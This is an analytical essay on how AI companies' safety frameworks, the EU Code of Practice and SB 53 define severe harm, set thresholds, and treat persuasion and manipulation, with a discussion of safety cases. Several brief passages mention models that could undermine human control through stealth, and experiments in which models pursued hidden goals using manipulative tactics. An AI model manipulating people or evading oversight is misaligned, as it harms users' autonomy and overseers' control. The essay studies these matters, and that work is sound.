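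The argument also involves a value judgement that no forecast can settle. Suppose two factories discharge waste into a river that is already too dirty for fish. One owner can show that closing their factory would not bring back any fish, because the other factory would expand. Some people would accept this as a reason to keep it open, while others would say that the owner should not poison rivers, whatever the neighbour does. Someone who takes the second view of AI could accept all of Anthropic's predictions and still object to its conclusion.

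Anthropic has made its use of the argument easier to check. In its regular Risk Reports, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own addition to the total is small. If it relies on a comparison with competitors to justify proceeding while the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how the comparison affected the decision and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Readers of such a report can apply a different baseline if they prefer.

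### How narrow should a definition be?

Companies have practical reasons for keeping the list short. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A safety team has limited time, and if it investigates every way a chatbot might upset someone, it may miss signs that the chatbot can help start an epidemic. Existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination already cover many of the smaller harms.

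Developers also need to be able to test for a risk. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The risk must have a plausible causal path to harm, the company must be able to measure the capability, the harm must reach the severity floor, the harm must be "net new" (people could not have caused it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021), and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Experts can write questions about solving problems in a pathogen laboratory and see whether a model answers them. It is much less clear what test would show that a model was going to concentrate power in too few hands.

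The measurement criterion is a problem because it can exclude an outcome that nobody has designed a good test for, however probable or terrible that outcome is. OpenAI partly makes up for this by keeping a second list of "Research Categories", which includes models that undermine their own safeguards, and by working on better ways to measure them. But an outcome on neither list may have nobody assigned to study it. Levidow made a similar point about resistant weeds.

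The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy is easier to defend, since society can often correct a slow mistake. But people may notice slow harm too late, or fail to agree that it is happening. In 1950, the harm from greenhouse gases would hardly have counted as immediate, and whether it counted as impossible to remedy would have depended on how much one trusted future governments to address it.

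A numerical threshold such as 50 deaths seems to make a law easier to enforce. Officials cannot lower it for a company they dislike, which addresses critics' complaint about undefined words like "serious" in the precautionary principle. Companies also know what they have to plan for. By contrast, two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a model has had a "significant impact" on society as a whole.

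SB 53 applies its threshold of more than 50 deaths mainly to forecasts. A developer has to judge whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk of exceeding it, but the law does not say what probability makes a risk material. A company that wanted to leave out a danger could accept the threshold and call the danger too remote, in which case the precise figure for severity does little good.

Short lists may also look more neutral than they are, because they include only outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are terrible, such as 10,000 deaths from an epidemic. A company that uses such a list gives a severity of zero to harm to elections, privacy or animals in its calculations. A person who thinks losing a free election is worse than a billion-dollar theft will see that as taking a side.

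A law can set different minimum levels of harm for different purposes. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including a loss of control over a model that causes a single death or bodily injury. Reporting one injury is much less burdensome for a company than publishing a plan to address every way a model might injure one person.

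## Why do AI frameworks treat manipulation so differently?

Companies and regulators treat manipulation differently partly because they disagree about how well AI can change people's minds, and partly because they disagree about whether doing so is a severe harm if nobody dies. Experiments since 2025 have measured how far chatbots can shift opinions, but these measurements can't settle how bad such shifts are.

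### On and off the list

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and set four risk levels. At Low, a model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At Medium, it matched an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a random person. At High, it matched a "country-wide change agent", and at Critical it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI was also worried about cost, because a good one-to-one conversation takes up a campaigner's time, while a model can hold any number of them for almost nothing. The company promised not to release a model that still scored above Medium in any category after safeguards.

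In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. It said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, that its rules already banned using its products to manipulate political views, and that persuasion did not fit the new framework's criteria. It said it would keep studying persuasion and investigating misuse, such as influence campaigns.

Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. In September 2025, Google added a capability threshold for manipulation, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google now marks the threshold as exploratory.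 The lower "Tracked Capability Levels" that Google added in April 2026 do not cover manipulation.

OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion among its risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the framework's other three risks, but it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

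### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. One can argue either way on all of them.

| A tracked risk must be | For tracking persuasion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** a causal path leads to severe harm | A government could use chatbots to stir up violence in a rival country | The path from changed opinions to mass death is long |
| **Measurable:** tests closely track the potential for that harm | Experiments can measure changes in belief | Many changes in belief are harmless or good |
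| **Severe:** thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | A civil war would qualify | A rigged election might not |
| **Net new:** impossible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | No campaign could afford a long talk with every voter | Propaganda is old |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once or cannot remedy it | Persuaded people may not want a remedy | Opponents can reply, and voters can vote again |

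In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that only the last criterion could technically explain the decision. He accepts the criterion's purpose, since a company has less need to prepare for a harm that society can deal with once it starts. But he thinks people might never try to undo the effects of persuasion, because the AI would have persuaded them not to. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince people that it was not at that level.

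This is largely a dispute about probability. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI expects the dangers of persuasion to stay mundane and reversible, and he expects them not to. If OpenAI shared his forecast, its fifth criterion would no longer be a reason to leave persuasion out.

Other critics disagreed with OpenAI for different reasons. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics and thinks persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children or people who know little about AI. A better forecast might not satisfy her, because harm to one child is far below a minimum severity of thousands of deaths. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, pointed instead to the models' growing persuasive power, which can be tested with evidence.

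An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought it reasonable for OpenAI to rely on its terms of service. He said that manipulation is hard to test for before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than a chemical attack. Persuasion can do good as well as harm. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories.

Google makes much the same prediction about society as OpenAI. It expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and thinks social defences against it are viable. But it concludes only that developers should not adopt very costly measures to prevent the theft of a model capable of manipulation. Google still tests its models for manipulation, so the two companies make similar forecasts but reach different decisions about what to track.

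### How far can a chatbot move people?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated it again. A control group did not have the conversation.

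The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

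Larger models were generally more persuasive, but training could matter more than size. A tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that society has to deal with persuasion, because tests at the leading companies will not stop a propagandist who uses a small free model.

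In related experiments on elections, chatbots moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues have a similar doubt about their own results, because they paid their participants, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

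Google's researchers looked at what people did as well as what they believed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics to reach it.

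On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, and more people agreed to sign a petition. But neither version significantly increased the number who gave up part of their payment to support the cause. On investments, both versions persuaded more people to stake money. On supplements, neither significantly changed what people did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a company that tests its model only on Americans may learn little about its effect elsewhere.

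These findings are evidence about the probability of harm, and further experiments could reduce the remaining uncertainty. Researchers could follow people for a year instead of a month, or record how often people discuss politics with chatbots when nobody pays them to. Researchers would also need to measure how changes in opinion affect votes, because a 10-point change in agreement does not mean that one person in ten would vote differently.

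Some models have probably already passed Medium on OpenAI's old scale, for which the standard was a randomly chosen person. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. OpenAI may have had better reasons for the change, and experiments on voters can't show what its motives were.

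### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by how it works. A manipulator gets around people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation always involves a "process harm", even if it fails. It causes an "outcome harm" only if people change their beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for them. By contrast, the EU AI Act bans manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google's own capability threshold also depends on the outcome.

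Definitions of manipulation differ even within Google. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes it as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Suppose a chatbot scares a smoker into quitting by claiming that one more cigarette would probably be fatal. King's definition would not cover this, because quitting is a good choice. Akbulut and colleagues would count the trick as a harm even though the smoker is better off.

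The choice of definition changes what people conclude from the experiments. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Yet the instructed version was no more successful on most measures, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. Someone who cares only about outcomes will therefore see little difference between the two versions, while someone who objects to the tactics themselves may think the instructed version is more than three times as bad.

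Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make it harder to separate manipulation from honest argument. Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, which sounds like honest argument. But when the newer version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. The Google researchers' eight tactics would not cover most factual errors either, although their definition of manipulation includes misrepresentation.

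Even perfect accuracy would not settle what counts as manipulation. David Rand, who worked on both sets of political experiments, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Courts let barristers present one-sided facts because the other side also gets to speak. If a chatbot gives a voter 25 accurate claims in favour of a policy and none against, some people will call that manipulation and others will call it campaigning, even if they agree that all the claims are true.

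### Is a changed vote a harm?

Suppose a chatbot campaign swings a national election. Nobody is hurt, the economy does no worse, and the new government is about as competent as its rival would have been. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this outcome falls below the severity floor, so it counts as zero harm. The EU AI Act gives more weight to the election itself. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to an EU commissioner, quotes a passage of the Act that lists "negative effects on democratic processes" among systemic risks.

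A defender of OpenAI's floor could say that advertisements and canvassers change votes all the time, and that voters persuaded by a chatbot still made up their own minds. A critic could answer that an election loses its purpose if the party with the best model can win it. They might agree on how many votes the chatbot changed. Under the swap test, their dispute would then be about valuation, because giving one side the other's probabilities would not resolve it.

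In 2023, OpenAI took a position closer to the critic's. It justified the High level by saying that such a model could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes, without mentioning deaths or money.

People who care about elections mainly because bad governments start wars or ruin economies have a different disagreement with OpenAI. They could accept its severity floor but argue that manipulation is likely enough to lead to a disaster above that floor. Historians and political scientists could at least offer evidence on how likely that is.

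### Small effects on many people

Manipulation may also do very little to each person. In a hypothetical election with 40 million voters, 2 million talk to one party's chatbot. If 4% of those 2 million switch to that party from its main rival, 80,000 votes move and the gap between the parties changes by 160,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which is enough to decide a very close election.

Akbulut and colleagues recognise this possibility. They chose to measure minor outcomes partly because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical, and partly because minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. But they studied one person at a time, and concede that this only partly addresses manipulation of a whole society.

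People who agree on the factual question of whether the campaign would move 80,000 votes can still disagree about whether it is a severe harm, because that depends on how they count harm. If the harm is the sum of what happened to each of the 80,000 voters, it may be tiny, since none of them may have lost anything they would complain about. But if the harm is the loss of a fair result, everyone in the country has suffered it, including the people who never spoke to the chatbot.

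Now suppose both parties use equally persuasive chatbots and their effects cancel out. Someone who cares only about the result sees no harm to the election, while someone who objects to manipulation itself sees twice as much of it as before. If an experiment confirmed that the effects cancel, both people would accept the finding and still disagree about the harm.

### What happens when nobody can measure the harm

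OpenAI's criteria require tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody can design such a test without first deciding what the harm is. This is easy for biological weapons, because everyone agrees that an epidemic would be terrible. For manipulation, test designers have to choose whether to measure manipulative tactics, changed beliefs, changed votes or damage to elections, and people disagree about which of these matter.

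If people can't agree on the harm, they are unlikely to agree on a test for it, and without a test the risk fails the criterion. The company can then drop manipulation from its list for what looks like a technical reason. It doesn't have to argue that a rigged election is harmless, so critics have no such argument to rebut.

Companies still have good reason to insist on proper tests. A test that counted every change of belief as harm would penalise a chatbot for talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. A developer that trained its models to score well on such a test might produce chatbots that never corrected anyone.

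But the lack of a good test cannot fully explain OpenAI's decision in 2025, because the company also left persuasion off its list of Research Categories, which can include capabilities with the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm even if OpenAI can't yet measure them rigorously. OpenAI may have doubted that persuasion could do the kind of harm it counts, or it may have thought that its usage rules and monitoring were enough. The first reason would be partly a judgement about what counts as harm, while the second would be a prediction. OpenAI's short explanation is consistent with both.

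## How do AI thresholds and safety cases allow for uncertainty and for disagreement over harm?

AI frameworks allow for uncertainty by requiring companies to act before a model has clearly reached a threshold, but they have no similar way to allow for disagreement over what counts as harm. Companies largely decide what counts themselves, when they choose which risks are acceptable and what a safety case has to prove.

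### Acting before the threshold

A company that waited for proof that its model was dangerous would often act too late. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" a safety buffer below its critical capability levels, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a test score of 80, scores have been rising by 5 points a month, and assessments are three months apart. The alert can then be set no higher than 65. If scores start rising by 10 points a month, it has to move down to 50.

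Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if fast progress makes the buffer too small. It may also adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. This is sensible when the first setting was too cautious, but Google would also have an incentive to do it just before a launch.

OpenAI has gone further in some cases, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A small trial may not be enough to rule it out. Suppose a threshold covers any model that enables at least 5% of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a company gives its model to 20 novices, none of whom succeeds. Even if the true success rate were 10%, a trial this small would have about a 12% chance of producing no successes. If none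 of 60 novices succeeded, the company could be much more confident that the model was below the threshold, because a true rate of 5% would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

OpenAI also treats the abilities it draws out of a model in a single attempt as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. Google builds the same caution into the definition of one of its lower levels, which a model reaches when its reasoning, stealth and awareness of its situation are good enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control without extra safeguards.

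Under all these rules, the company can relax a precaution if new evidence, such as a larger trial or a better test, shows that it was unnecessary.

### The EU Code's safety margin

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks its signatories for a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, a company that is deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a margin that is appropriate for the risk. The margin must take account of possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

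- the sources of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, or a poor record of accuracy for similar assessments
- the safeguards, which someone may get around, switch off or subvert

Each of these concerns what will happen. A company that expects its filter to stop 99% of dangerous requests might plan for 90%, which means assuming that ten times as many get through. Like the uncertainty factors in chemical limits, this margin protects the public against a mistaken estimate. The measure does not mention the possibility that the company has omitted or underweighted an outcome that other people consider harmful. The word "appropriate" would allow a wider margin for more serious risks, but the company decides which risks are more serious, and the Code sets no minimum margin.

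Like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, one of the Code's recitals (the introductory clauses that explain its principles) leaves open what to do when the data are good and people still disagree about whether the outcome is bad. The recital says the precautionary principle is particularly important for systemic risks where missing or poor scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The word "yet" implies that enough data would complete the assessment. The recital concludes that companies should extrapolate the pace of AI adoption and research when they identify risks, which is also a matter of forecasting.

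### Could a margin cover disagreement about harm?

A safety margin can absorb some disagreement about severity even if it wasn't designed to. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 5 expected deaths, and a company applies a tenfold margin, so that it releases a model only if its own estimate is below 0.5. Its estimate is 0.4. If all its probabilities turn out to be ten times too low, the true total is 4, still under the limit. If the probabilities are right but a critic thinks every outcome is ten times as bad as the company does, the critic's total is also 4. But if the probabilities are too low and we also accept the critic's view of severity, the total is 40. The margin can cover either problem but not both, and the company has already set it aside for errors in probability.

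The margin does nothing for an outcome that the company leaves off its list, because ten times zero is still zero.

A safety margin is also harder to set for disagreement over values than for uncertainty about probability, because the cautious direction is less clear. People who agree that an epidemic is a harm also agree that a higher probability of one is worse, so caution means assuming a higher probability. There is no such agreement about some other outcomes, such as the shift in the global balance of power that Anthropic lists among its concerns.

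OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule this out. A company could still apply a similar rule to values, treating an outcome as a harm whenever a substantial group of affected people regards it as one. But the list of harms would become very long and would include some of the effects of caution. For example, patients waiting for a new drug could reasonably call it a harm to delay a model that would speed up the research. Neither the Code nor any of the three companies' frameworks contains such a rule.

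### Who decides what is acceptable?

The Code leaves it to companies to "describe and justify" how they decide that a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks they must always assess, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They explain why using these tiers keeps the risks acceptable. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

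Because companies must give this justification, the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, can ask them about values. For example, an official could ask why a company's tiers for manipulation depend on changed beliefs rather than damage to elections. But the Code does not define "acceptable", so a company can reply that its criteria are the right ones for the harms it has chosen to count.

Companies must also state whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences their decisions to go ahead, though a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so. Elsewhere the Code lists interviews with laypeople, surveys and community consultations as optional ways to gather information about a risk, such as a model's effects on vulnerable people. Such a consultation could reveal that people object to something the company had never considered a harm, and the company would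 then have to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's framework says the company "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders on its risk assessments and safeguards.

Anthropic's policy raises the question of values more directly. In each Risk Report, the company must explain whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks and, if so, why. Suppose it expects misuse of a model to cause 6 deaths in the coming year and faster drug research to save 300 lives. A simple count favours release. Someone could accept both figures and still object because they believe a company may not expose strangers to a deadly risk to benefit other people. The report would at least state the company's judgement, so that person could dispute it.

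The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make this judgement. Colleagues first comment on a draft, concentrating on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Outside reviewers may also publish their disagreements with the report's key claims, and nothing prevents them from disputing the claim about benefits. But Anthropic chooses them for their experience in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and tendencies. That experience qualifies them to dispute its probabilities but gives them no special authority on how to weigh lives against progress. The policy requires a full outside review only in limited cases, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

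Google says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For example, if a model greatly helps with cyberattacks, Google thinks the likely loss of innovation outweighs the benefit of very strong security against theft, given automated defences and society's ability to adapt. But it recommends exceptional security for a model that could replace a whole team of AI researchers, even if this substantially slows innovation.

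Older industries also take cost into account. A common rule requires them to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to stop when further reductions would cost far too much. Google's test is therefore not unusual, but it does not specify how much to give up for a given reduction in risk. Two people could agree on how likely thieves are to steal a model and how many research projects stricter security would delay, yet disagree about whether the delay was worth it. Google can also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) outweigh the risks, but it sets no method for comparing them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to great uncertainty, effects on public goods and harms that nobody can quantify, all of which are common in frontier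 AI.

### Missing risk tolerances

Most companies have not said how much risk they would accept. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Meta scored 22% for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

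| What SaferAI looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A description of the harm the company would not accept | Meta 75%, xAI 50%, Google 10% |
| Severity combined with probability | No company above 10% |
| Outside guidance or public input on the tolerance | Google 10%, almost all others 0% |

The first row shows that some companies have begun to address the question of values. Meta describes "catastrophic outcomes" for each type of risk, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which California's single-incident rule would probably exclude. xAI sets its misuse limit at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Outsiders can compare and dispute these definitions, which is much harder when a company refers only to "severe harm".

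The second row mostly concerns uncertainty. A company may know which disasters it wants to prevent and still hesitate to state a probability that it can't estimate well. That excuse doesn't apply to the third row, because a company can ask the public which outcomes it would find intolerable without estimating how likely they are. SaferAI also found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left certain risks out.

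The scores measure what a framework contains, not how good it is. A company could therefore score well by precisely stating a tolerance that most people would find outrageous. SaferAI also scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which lacked the current rules on Risk Reports.

In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a literature review. Because companies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, their safeguards are no longer tied to particular accidents or harms, which makes them harder to justify. The problem is worst for harms that model tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately, without explaining how they decide whether the total is acceptable. For example, it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues consider the lack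 of harm-based criteria a departure from established risk management, and say affected members of the public should be among those who help fix it.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases are supposed to make this kind of reasoning explicit. They became a formal requirement in Britain's offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used way to diagram one. The main claim goes at the top, the smaller claims that together support it go beneath, and the evidence goes at the bottom. Definitions and descriptions of the setting go in boxes at the side. The argument is open to revision because new evidence can defeat a claim that once looked sound.

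The table uses the invented example of a company that wants to show that its chatbot will not help terrorists.

| Part | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim** | The release is acceptably safe for the coming year | Both values and probability |
| **Unacceptable outcomes** | A biological attack that kills more than 50 people | Values: which outcomes count, and from what severity |
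| **Threat models** | A small group uses the chatbot to plan an attack | Mainly probability, but only for the listed outcomes |
| **Evidence** | Trials with novices, attempts to get past the safeguards | Mainly probability |
| **Confidence** | The company is 90% sure that the risk is below its limit | Probability, though values determine how sure is sure enough |

In a safety case, the definition of unacceptable outcomes determines which threats the authors investigate, and those threats determine which evidence they collect. A reviewer who starts from the evidence and works upwards may find every step sound and never notice that the case leaves out an outcome. The omission is in the definition, which appears at the side of the page and is not supported by any experiment.

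Some safety cases also need a baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims and arguments used in safety cases. One class is the comparative argument, in which a system is judged safe because it is no worse than some baseline. Anyone making this argument has to choose the baseline, as companies do in their frameworks.

Whoever writes a safety case must also choose which part of a model's life to cover. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls earlier work on AI safety cases valuable for thinking about deployment risks, but argues that a case has to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life. The choice affects which harms the case includes. Google, for instance, requires its safeguards against misuse to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it releases a model to the public, but not before it uses the model internally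 or develops it further.

Experts disagree about how much safety cases will help, according to the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Writing a safety case forces researchers to state their assumptions and think about rare failures. But someone asked to argue that a system is safe may look harder for reasons to believe it than for reasons to doubt it. Ziosi and colleagues write that safety cases suit mature technologies best and become less useful when the risks are numerous, badly defined or hard to model. Safety cases also can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

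### One body of evidence, two claims

Suppose the company's top claim is that the release carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a biological attack that kills more than 50 people in the coming year. Its analysts expect about five groups to try to use the chatbot for such an attack. Tests suggest that each group has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. Trials with novices suggest that a group that gets past them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding because of the chatbot's help. The risk is then about 5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The analysts know these figures are rough, but they are 90% confident that the true risk is below the limit.

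Now suppose a regulator asks for a wider claim. The company must show that the risk of such an attack is below 1 in 10,000, and that the risk of someone using the chatbot for a secret campaign that changes the result of a national election is below 1 in 1,000. The company submits the same evidence, none of which concerns elections. The regulator has no other evidence and is 50% confident that the election risk is within its limit.

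The wider claim is true only if both halves are true, so the regulator can't be more confident in it than in the weaker half. Adding the chances that each half is false gives the lowest possible confidence. If the first half has a 10% chance of being false and the second has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one is false is at most 60%, so the wider claim has at least a 40% chance of being true.

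| Confidence about attacks | Confidence about elections | Confidence in the wider claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40% to 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 49% to 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even if the company spent another year on laboratory trials and became certain about biological attacks, it could be no more than 50% confident in the wider claim. A larger safety margin, such as cutting the risk of an attack to 1 in 100,000, would leave the second half of the claim just as doubtful.

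Once everybody agrees on the wider claim, the remaining question is factual, and the company can start to collect evidence about elections. Before that, people with different values may disagree about which claim the company should have to prove. Someone who doesn't consider a manipulated election a severe harm will regard the first safety case as complete, while someone who does can accept every figure in it and still call it unfinished. That complaint will sound like a request for more evidence, so the company may respond with more of the kind it already has.

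A narrow claim, like a short list of risks, is easier to test. A narrow safety case is honest as long as its authors don't describe it as proof that the model is safe.

### Arguing about values in the open

Porter and colleagues propose a broader kind of case, meant to show that the use of a system is ethically acceptable as well as safe. They consider the use ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy the system. Their template, called PRAISE, rests on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting people's autonomy and distributing benefits and risks fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four. The template also includes a separate argument for choosing these principles, so that critics can challenge the choice.

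They illustrate it with an imaginary fleet of self-driving taxis serving an area five miles wide around a city's main railway station. The case first lists every group the taxis might affect, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the operator and the council. Three tables then show how each group benefits, which risks it still faces after the safeguards, and how the taxis limit its control over its own life. For each hazard, the kind of harm, the likelihood and the severity are determined separately.

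Porter and colleagues then compare the tables. No group should bear only risks, so the case fails if taxi drivers lose their jobs and get nothing in return. If no change can prevent a group from bearing only risks, they assume that deployment would be unacceptable. Groups that face a risk for very little benefit should receive more benefits or some other compensation. Porter and colleagues also check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for instance by making cheap transport harder to find for poorer residents.

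Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what is left. They go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. In the taxi example, the groups might agree on condition that the drivers receive retraining, and that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse than an agreed level.

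An ordinary safety case for the taxis might cover collisions but not the drivers' jobs. Under PRAISE, the case would have to include a reason for leaving the drivers out. A case for the chatbot would also have to include a reason for leaving out voters, because the template includes a direct question about whether a system deceives people or unduly nudges them. A company could no longer omit manipulation just by defining catastrophe narrowly.

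But Porter and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy is still open to debate. They also leave open how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or discrimination, and whether to set thresholds for how much of each is tolerable. The template therefore identifies questions about harm that people still have to debate.

The word "reasonably" raises a similar problem. Porter and colleagues count only objections that people could justify to others who also want a fair agreement, but somebody has to decide which objections pass that test. If a taxi company dismisses the drivers' objection as unreasonable, the dispute about harm becomes a dispute about reasonableness. Porter and colleagues worry that rich and powerful parties will dominate the discussion, so they recommend good representation for vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist,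 to keep it fair. But if every group's objection counts as reasonable, each group has something close to a veto.

Scale is another difficulty, because it is hard to say who could speak for everyone a general-purpose model may affect. The taxis affect a few identifiable groups in one part of one city, and the council could invite them all to a meeting. A general-purpose model may affect people in almost every country, many of whom will never use it or know that a company is deciding whether to release it.

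Habli and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PRAISE, extended the approach to frontier models in 2025 in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and acknowledges the trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the ethical and social arguments to the technical ones, so that a reader can trace a claim about fairness to the tests behind it. A grounded case follows established safety engineering practice, including attention to the setting in which people will use the system.

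This would let a critic of the chatbot's narrow safety case point to the missing argument about elections as a defect in the case itself. The company would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a given gain in safety, because the method requires authors to explain such trade-offs but does not supply the weights. Two teams with the same test results could follow the method carefully and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release the model.

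## Which procedures can settle or record disagreement over outcomes?

A legislature can settle which outcomes count as harm for legal purposes, and a prohibition can rule some of them out regardless of the benefits. Surveys, citizens' panels and a method called multicriteria mapping can record where people disagree and whether this affects their conclusions. None of these procedures can make people share the same values.

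### How multicriteria mapping works

Multicriteria mapping is a structured interview in which people compare several ways of reaching a goal, using criteria they choose themselves. It dates from the late 1990s. The interview takes roughly two to three hours (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025, *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*).

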